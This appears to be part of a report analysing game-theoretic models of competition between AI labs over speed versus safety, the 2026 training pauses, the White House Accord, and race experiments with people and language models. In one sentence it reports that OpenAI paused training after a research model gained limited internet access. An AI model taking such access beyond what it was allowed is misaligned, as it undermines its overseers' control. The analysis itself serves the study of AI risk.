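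Governments could reward safety much more by requiring labs to meet a standard before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A lab that failed to meet the standard could lose a whole product launch, but one that met it would gain nothing by being safer still.

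### Safety work that lowers a capability score

Safety work can also lower a lab's score on a capability ranking. Suppose a lab removes material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, and its model then does worse on hacking tests. The lab's loss depends on how much its customers care about those tests.

Some public rankings measure hacking ability, but many don't. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's index of hacking ability among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Arena added Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to its rankings for web development and AI agents, neither of which covers hacking. A lab that competes mainly on rankings like Arena's may lose few customers by filtering its training data.

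A clear leader could also accept the loss even if its customers did care about hacking scores, as in the contest with one capability prize. If a rival caught up, a lab that had relied on its lead might stop filtering its data, while a lab whose customers ignored hacking scores would continue.

Filtering training data probably uses few of the chips and researchers that labs compete for. A safety measure that took a fifth of a lab's compute would be a much harder test of what the lab will give up for safety while competing for rank.

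## One budget for speed and safety

In the contests described so far, some lab always wins the prize. If the labs share a risk of catastrophe that could destroy the prize, each has a stake in its rivals' safety as well as its own. Economists model this by letting each lab choose between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the shared risk.

In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team has a fixed level of capability and can give up some of it to make its system safer. The team with the most left over builds the first AI, and only that team's safety matters. In this model, the danger can grow when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Later models replace the fixed capabilities with choices about resources, and several of them change who can cause a catastrophe.

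### Does expensive compute make labs safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let labs buy as much compute as they like at a set price. A lab uses X_p units to improve its model's performance, p, and X_s units to improve its safety, s:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α / p^θ.

Safety, s, is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so s = 19 means a 5% chance of causing one. A and B measure the lab's productivity. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in a Tullock contest. The prize for first place is worth 1. In the main version, any lab can cause a disaster, and if one does, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses d.

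Jensen and colleagues find the equilibria by computer, replacing each lab's choice with its best reply to the others until nothing changes. For identical labs, the payoffs also lead to a simple condition that isn't in the paper. If k labs each have a probability δ of causing a disaster, they divide their compute so that

X_p/X_s = (β/α)·[(k−1)/(k(1+kd)δ) − θ].

Suppose two labs compete, each lab's loss from a disaster equals the value of first place (d = 1), α equals β, and capability doesn't make safety harder (θ = 0). In an equilibrium where each lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, it uses 3.3 times as much compute for performance as for safety. Where the chance is 1%, it uses 17 times as much. Labs whose models are already fairly safe have little reason to make them safer while a rival is racing.

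When compute becomes more expensive, identical labs buy less of it for both safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues find that safety then improves only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so that α/β is 1, and a lab quadruples the compute it spends on each. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half, because the more capable model is so much harder to make safe. More expensive compute would therefore make the industry safer. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 41%, so more expensive compute would make the industry less safe. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real models, so we can't tell from their result whether the recent compute shortage has helped or hurt safety.

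Jensen and colleagues also consider selling compute more cheaply to one lab. A large enough discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can put its cheap compute into safety. This assumes that performance has no value beyond winning. Smaller discounts can backfire, even when they go to a lab that is somewhat more careful than its rivals. They checked these patterns at many test values and call them robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

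### The least careful lab

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the least careful lab sets the risk for everyone. Each lab chooses how loosely to restrict its system, x. A looser system competes better, but a catastrophe occurs if any lab's x reaches some unknown level, so the risk depends on the highest x chosen. Polborn's opening example is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a risk that would depend only on the most powerful bomb.

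If a catastrophe occurs, every lab loses 1. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize worth v in a Tullock contest with decisiveness γ, in which x takes the place of spending. Loosening the restrictions does not directly reduce a lab's payoff.

A lab that is more careful than the boldest one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the labs therefore choose the same x, even if they value the prize differently. The lab that values it most has the strongest reason to go further than the others, so its preferences determine how much risk the whole industry takes. Polborn's condition for a shared level of x to be an equilibrium is

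((k−1)/k²) · γv/(1 + v/k) ≤ ε,

where v is the prize as the most eager lab values it, and ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. The left-hand side measures what a lab gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. If the risk rises in proportion to x, the least dangerous equilibrium has a probability of catastrophe of

P = 1 / (1 + k²(1 + v/k)/((k−1)γv)).

With two labs, a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 3, the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 6.7%. Each lab accepts this risk even though it would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could gain by winning. If the decisiveness is 30 instead of 3, P rises to 42%.

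The formula accounts only for small changes in x, so it can understate the risk when there are more labs. With three labs, a prize of 0.1 and a γ of 30, the formula gives a risk of 39.2%. But a lab that loosens its restrictions by 2% raises its chance of winning from 33% to 48%, while the risk rises only to 40.0%. The lab gains from this change, so 39.2% isn't an equilibrium. The table compares the formula's results with the lowest risk at which no lab would gain from a change of any size. The corrected figures aren't in the paper.

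| Labs | γ = 3, formula | γ = 3, corrected | γ = 30, formula | γ = 30, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Polborn's main conclusion about the number of labs still holds in these cases after the correction. If the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, labs are most reckless when only two compete, and adding more labs reduces the risk. But in a very decisive contest, the reduction is much smaller than the formula implies.

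These figures are also the optimistic case. Taking no care is always an equilibrium too, because a lab that tightens its restrictions alone can't lower the risk. Polborn expects labs to settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they chose one after another.

### A fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, first model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

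A simplified contest, which isn't in the paper, shows why this can happen. Each lab puts a share f of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's speed spending, and if it wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability f. Winning safely is worth v, and a catastrophe costs every lab 1. In the symmetric equilibrium,

f/(1−f) = (k−1)v/(k(v+1)).

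With a prize of 1, labs put 20% of their resources into speed when there are two of them, 25% when there are three and 29% when there are five. A lab's carelessness does harm only if that lab wins, and each lab is less likely to win as rivals enter. The risk therefore rises with the number of labs even for a prize of 0.1, where Polborn's model gives the opposite result.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms still race, although they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose the prize and the loss are both 1 and any lab's AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom. A lab expects to lose 0.2 if it gets there first and 0.6 if its rival does. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, yet it still wants to win. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms that a catastrophe would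 harm anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning. Every player's payoff includes the same catastrophic loss, so the loss cancels out of the condition that determines when players deploy, and even a much worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. The loss cancels only if it is the same whichever choice a player makes. In Polborn's model it doesn't cancel, because a lab that goes further than its rivals raises the probability of the catastrophe.

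The critical market size matters for compute policy too. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the decision to restrict compute would therefore depend on how many firms are competing, while in Jensen and colleagues' model it would depend on how much harder it is to make more capable models safe.

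### Gan's race and the common rule

Gan extends the single-lab model of the takeoff period to three competing labs. This period runs from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. Even though safety research's share is fixed, a faster lab weakens safety because safety researchers learn less before each new level of capability arrives.

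A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth a fixed amount, and one also wins a prize worth v times that amount. Arriving early helps a lab win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets v to 3 and κ to 0.075, so a lab's chance of winning rises from 33% when all three are tied to 55% when it leads both rivals by a year.

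Whether a lab slows down depends on how much danger another month of delay removes. Gan calls this the value of a month, V, and measures it as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. With k labs and a monthly discount rate r, a lab accepts another month only if

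V ≥ kr + κ(k−1)v/(k+v).

The first term appears because a lab causes only 1/k of the industry's hazard but bears the whole loss from its own delay. The second term is the value of the lost chance of winning. If one rule sets the research share for all the labs, their order of arrival doesn't change, so they should accept the month's delay whenever V is at least r.

With Gan's numbers, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3% of the hazard. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the risk to rivals and 7.5 from the contest. Under a rule that binds every lab, a 0.25% reduction is enough.

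| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count the full hazard they cause | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

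The share of the gap due to the contest depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Making labs count the full hazard first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%. The 91% share is so high because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

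Gan assumes the 18 months, taking them and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use 50% of their compute for research, and chooses κ to make 50% an equilibrium. The contest therefore has to account for whatever discounting and the shared hazard don't, and Gan acknowledges that this is true of the contest's 94% share of the gap between the two thresholds. The same formula would give a share of about 72% if labs were less patient and discounted the future at 12% a year instead of Gan's 3%.

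Several other inputs change the results:

- If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first accounts for 69% of the gap and removing it second for 20%, with an average of 44%.
- If the prize is as large as one lab's ordinary value instead of three times as large, and κ stays the same, labs use 8.4% of their compute for research and the risk falls to 49%.
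- If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose 50%.

The second figure comes from Gan's case in which the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's total value.

The common rule also looks better in the model than it would in practice. The model leaves out everything the public would gain from more capable AI, so the only drawback of slowing down is that the industry discounts payoffs that arrive later. A rule that allowed a delay of at most 12 months would set research at 7.7% of compute and leave a 47% risk, which is probably a fairer guide to what regulation could achieve under Gan's assumptions.

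Gan finds that the incentive to race would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and omit details, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### Why the models disagree about more competitors

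In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that danger rises with the number of firms, but Polborn finds that when the prize is small, labs are most reckless if there are only two of them.

The disagreement isn't about the contest. In both Polborn's and Gan's models, the advantage a lab gains from a small step ahead is proportional to

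(k−1)v/(k(k+v)),

and the condition for Jensen and colleagues' labs contains the same term, with v equal to 1/d. The papers don't make this comparison. Adding labs has two effects on the term. A small step is less likely to decide a contest with many competitors, but each lab also has less to lose in a catastrophe because it is less likely to win the prize.

The models differ in how much of the added danger a lab takes into account. If the least careful lab sets the risk, a lab that goes further than the others raises the chance of its own destruction by the full amount, however many rivals it has. In Gan's baseline, each lab carries only 1/k of the industry's hazard, so the pressure to speed up is k times as large. The table shows how this pressure changes with the number of labs, relative to its level with two labs. It covers only the reward from the contest and leaves out discounting.

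| Labs | Prize of 0.1, least careful lab sets the risk | Prize of 0.1, each lab carries 1/k of it | Prize of 3, least careful lab sets the risk | Prize of 3, each lab carries 1/k of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Gan chose the 1/k rule to isolate the effect of competition. The rule implies that a new lab makes every existing lab less dangerous, which isn't realistic, so Gan also tries a version in which each lab's hazard is fixed. The pressure then peaks at three labs, as in the fourth column, so labs may become more careful when a fourth enters. But every new lab adds its own hazard, and total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases with one to five labs.

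The effect of a new lab also depends on where its resources come from. In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own compute, whereas a lab that draws on a fixed pool leaves less for the others. Suppose an industry has 100 senior researchers, split evenly between labs, and each lab needs ten of them to make its models acceptably safe. With two labs, safety takes a fifth of each lab's researchers, but with five labs it takes half. Labs already compete for the same chips and staff, so over a year or two the fixed pool is closer to their situation.

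Which assumption is right depends on the kind of catastrophe. If all frontier models share the same hidden flaw, the boldest lab may reveal it for everyone, as in Polborn's model. If each lab can have a separate accident, more labs mean more chances for something to go wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that labs' risks are positively correlated because their systems use similar methods, but labs with correlated risks can still have separate accidents. More labs therefore probably mean more risk, though Polborn's result is a good reason not to expect the labs in a two-lab industry to be careful.

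### From a Tullock contest to an all-pay auction

A small safety effort slightly lowers a lab's chance of winning when the contest's decisiveness (γ) is low, but nearly eliminates it when decisiveness is high. Suppose two labs have equal budgets and one moves 10% of its speed budget to safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47% with γ = 1, to 37% with γ = 5, and to 4% with γ = 30. As γ approaches infinity, the lab becomes certain to lose, as it would be in an all-pay auction.

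Total spending also approaches the all-pay result as γ rises when labs choose how much money to spend. In a Tullock contest for a prize of v, each of k equal labs spends γ(k−1)v/k², as long as γ is at most k/(k−1). Two labs therefore spend half the prize between them when γ is 1 and all of it when γ is 2. When γ is above 2, no fixed amount is an equilibrium for two labs and they have to randomise, as in the all-pay auction.

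Labs in Polborn's model don't randomise, because being less careful costs no money. A bidder in an all-pay auction sometimes bids low to save money, but a lab saves none by tightening its restrictions. Once γ is high enough, every lab chooses the loosest restrictions possible, even when the prize is trivially small.

Gan's κ has the same role as γ, but it applies to differences in arrival dates instead of ratios of effort. The formulas are identical if effort is e^(−T), where T is the arrival date in months. Halving κ lowers research from 50% of compute to 8%, and the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises research to the 95% limit and the risk to 81%. The results therefore depend heavily on a number nobody has measured. If customers can easily switch to a model that arrives six months later, the race is much less dangerous than if the first model to arrive keeps the market.

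### When labs can watch each other

Labs in these models choose once, whereas real labs can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, below a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and the hazard can grow as that capability gets further ahead of safety.

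Suppose two firms are tied at the safety level. Advancing only as fast as safety is jointly at least as good for them as racing forever if the hazard from racing is at least (1−g)a, where a is the growth rate of both firms' profits when both race. The hazard here is an average that accounts for rising danger and discounting. For example, if profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as the firms do (g = 0.5), the threshold is a hazard of 5% a year.

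The firms may not reach a better joint outcome even when one exists. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. If a firm gets ahead in the pacing equilibrium, it eventually pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

So a frightening enough risk can restrain two selfish firms without a regulator, provided they can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which assumes that stopping is permanent, finds that firms also go further into danger when they learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped.

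Competition can even make firms too slow. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model, two firms decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. A strong first-mover advantage can make both release too early. But if their systems share flaws, a firm learns whether its own system is safe by watching its rival's, so each may wait for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe system after release, so this result doesn't extend to a catastrophe that ends the industry.

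### The 2026 pauses

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

No lab has tried anything so drastic, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The second pause followed a specific failure, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down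 simply because the race is dangerous.

Anthropic's delay is a better test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called six weeks very substantial because US frontier labs "are rarely more than a few months apart".

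Gan's contest gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If three labs are level and one arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.1%. The delay also lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the lab's own value. In the racing equilibrium, the lower risk from a short delay almost exactly offsets the lower chance of winning and the loss from waiting, because otherwise the lab would already have chosen a different speed. A lab that cares only about its own payoff could therefore delay by six weeks, as long as it believes the risk is about as high as Gan assumes.

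The delay may also barely slow progress. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and a lab's available compute keeps growing while it waits. For the same reason, a lab in Gan's model that halves its research share for the whole takeoff period arrives only about four months later.

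If the forecast is right, the delay lowers Anthropic's chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point. The slower progress also improves safety very little. On Gan's assumptions, a single lab arriving six weeks late lowers the industry's risk by about one percentage point, and arriving two or three days late lowers it by less than a tenth of a point.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This may matter more than the delay because it moves effort directly from speed to safety, whereas a delay leaves open what people do with the extra time. A lab rewarded only for its rank would not make this transfer unless alignment work also improved its products, but a lab that fears a common hazard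 might make it even without that benefit.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and that it wants other companies to follow its example. It is too early to know whether any will. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rivals, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September essay. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a statement from OpenAI that AI progress may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it.

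A lab that is racing at full speed can still sincerely ask a government to stop every lab from racing, though it gives up nothing by asking unless it also slows down. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to the monitoring, outside audits and board oversight mentioned earlier, and to have internal teams check that their controls work. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says governments might later turn the steps into law.

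Gan points out that it doesn't address speed. Each lab still chooses its own research share, so in the model it gains as much from speeding up as before. Making the same four steps compulsory wouldn't change this.

The Accord could still lower risk if the audits led labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, a larger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. But racing labs would respond to the lower danger by moving faster, using all their remaining compute for capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

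Better safety methods have a similar effect. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but labs would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. Labs in Gan's model don't choose their own safety share, so the model can't predict whether the audits would raise that share.

Audits might also help labs restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier when firms can see each other's internal capabilities, and an outside auditor could reveal those capabilities before a product launch. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so this benefit depends on what they choose to disclose. All six signatories are American. In Polborn's model, the risk depends on the least careful serious competitor, which could be a lab that hasn't signed.

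## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

All these models assume that labs work out their best choices against their rivals. Researchers can test that assumption by paying people to play the games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a two-player race in which each player acted as a company choosing between speed and safety.

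### The rules of the race

In each round, both players choose a safe or unsafe move at the same time. A safe move advances a player 1 step, and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both play safe, each earns 1 point, and if both play unsafe, each earns 2. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 points and the other earns 0.6. An unsafe move therefore earns 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival does.

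The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

Only a player who wins or ties for the lead can be penalized for unsafe moves, through a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback equals a preset maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time has a 30% chance of losing all its points.

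Different groups of participants faced maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. When the maximum risk is above about 13%, both players do better if both play safe, but a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival loses the prize and earns only about 5 points.

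Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria among four strategies. Two are always safe and always unsafe, and the other two open with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, both players are always unsafe. At 90%, both open with a safe move and then copy each other, so they stay safe throughout. Always playing unsafe isn't an equilibrium at 90% because a player would rather finish half a step behind an unsafe rival, with about 17 points, than tie and probably lose everything.

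### What people did

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

In equilibrium, unsafe play drops from almost constant at a 60% risk to almost none at 90%, but people behaved the same at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people safer. People's choices among gambles before the race didn't predict how they played. If managers responded to risk the same way, a regulator who made a reckless winner much more likely to lose everything would gain far less safety than the equilibrium suggests.

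Even the higher figure at 10% may not be due to the lower risk. The experimenters added that group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60%-risk group and 43% in the 90%-risk group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better. In a regression that included the risk level and the state of the race, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4. For a player who would otherwise play unsafe 45% of the time, this raises the rate to 66%. The estimate is uncertain, because it fell by more than half and just missed statistical significance in a preregistered analysis that let each pair have its own baseline level of unsafe play.

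The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe move, being further ahead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. The experiment didn't assign positions at random, which would have separated the effect of position from the players' existing recklessness.

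Everyone in the experiment had a rival and a prize to win. No group played alone or for a smaller prize, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

### How the race differs from competition between labs

The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and an unsafe move earned an extra 2.8 pence. People may take risks with £2 that managers would not take with their company.

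The setback in the experiment is also private, whereas in models of a common hazard, one lab's accident can ruin every lab. A player can escape the setback by coming second, but a lab couldn't escape a catastrophe caused by a rival's system that way, so the equilibrium at 90% might not hold with a common hazard. But because a reckless winner bears the whole loss, players also have a reason for care that labs partly lack, and people still played unsafe more than half the time.

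Each player has only two possible moves and no budget to divide, so the experiment can't test predictions about the share of a budget that goes to safety. A player who makes a safe move always gives up half a step and 1.4 points, so the race also doesn't capture how one lab's spending can make safety work more expensive for others when they compete for the same researchers and chips.

### Language models in the same race

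In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Five were built for speed and low cost: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The table shows how often players chose the unsafe move. The theoretical prediction comes from a version of the game in which more successful strategies gradually spread through a population. The figures for people exclude the first round.

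| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of these models made the predicted switch, although the Gemini models became safer as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level.

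Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Opus played unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its 33% average implies that it also nearly always played safe at 60% risk, where the equilibrium prediction is unsafe play. This pattern would give the highest payoff to two players who were certain to make the same choice, since joint safety has a higher payoff than joint unsafe play once the maximum risk passes 13%. Pham and colleagues don't make this comparison. A model playing a copy of itself may benefit from reasoning this way, but a lab can't count on its rivals to make the same choice it does.

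People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns. People's games fell into all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into just three. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of people's average rate, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns, so a model that matches people's average is not necessarily a good stand-in for them.

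The instructions affected the models' play more than anything in the game did. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the attitude to risk they showed before the race was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play.

Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. But the number of players also changed the points. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 0.33 points a round in a race of three and loses 0.2 in a race of five. The results therefore can't settle, even for these two language models, whether more labs mean more danger, a question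 on which the common-hazard models disagree.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models may do much better, but without the same test, their choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

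### Overbidding in all-pay auctions

All-pay auction experiments test equilibrium more clearly, because the players choose an amount to spend. In *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016) had 138 students at California Polytechnic State University bid in 40 rounds, with new opponents each round. The researchers set the prizes so that the average equilibrium bid was 267 tokens ($2.67) in all three versions.

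| Bidders and prizes | Average bid | Total bids | Total value of prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bidders, one prize of 800 | 341 | 1,022 | 800 |
| Three bidders, two prizes of 400 | 205 | 616 | 800 |
| Six bidders, two prizes of 800 | 354 | 2,125 | 1,600 |

Students overspent by about 30% when a third of the bidders could win, but spent 23% less than the prizes were worth when two thirds could. Overbidding shrank with experience, but Allison and colleagues estimate that by the end total bids were still 20% too high with one prize for three bidders and 21% too low with two.

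Most of the excess came from very high bids. With one prize for three bidders, 17% of bids were within 5% of the prize's value, compared with 3% in equilibrium. Students did vary their bids widely, as the theory requires. In the same version, 72% bid almost nothing at least once and almost the full value of the prize at least once.

The equilibrium prediction that equal bidders break even also failed. Students started with $20 and finished with an average of about $16 when three bidders competed for one prize, and $15 when six competed for two. Four students in the six-bidder version bid practically nothing in all 40 rounds and kept their $20. If labs overbid in the same way, a lab would be better off on average if a regulator excluded it from the race, so the threat of exclusion would be an even weaker safety policy than it is in equilibrium.

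With three bidders, winner-take-all scoring awards one prize, and last-place scoring awards two equal prizes, so only the last-place bidder gets nothing. In theory, if the total value of the prizes is fixed, the scoring rule changes only the spread of spending, not the total. Here, total spending was 40% lower under last-place scoring than under winner-take-all.

This matters most when speed and safety share a budget. In the earlier example of five labs with 20 each to spend and a prize of 100, each lab spent about 6.9 on safety under any scoring rule. If labs instead act as if the prize were worth 28% more when only the winner is paid, and 23% less when every lab but the last is paid, each spends 5.3 on safety in the first case and 8.7 in the second. These figures are extrapolated from the experiment to labs and aren't in the paper.

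When the contest is a safety ranking, the same behaviour works against last-place scoring. In the earlier example where a lab's accident risk halves with each additional unit of average spending, the average lab kept 66% of its original risk under winner-take-all scoring and 52% under last-place scoring. If total spending differs from the equilibrium by the amounts seen in the experiment but keeps the same pattern, the figures become 62% and 60%, and last-place scoring loses almost all of its advantage.

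### Rules of thumb in Blotto games

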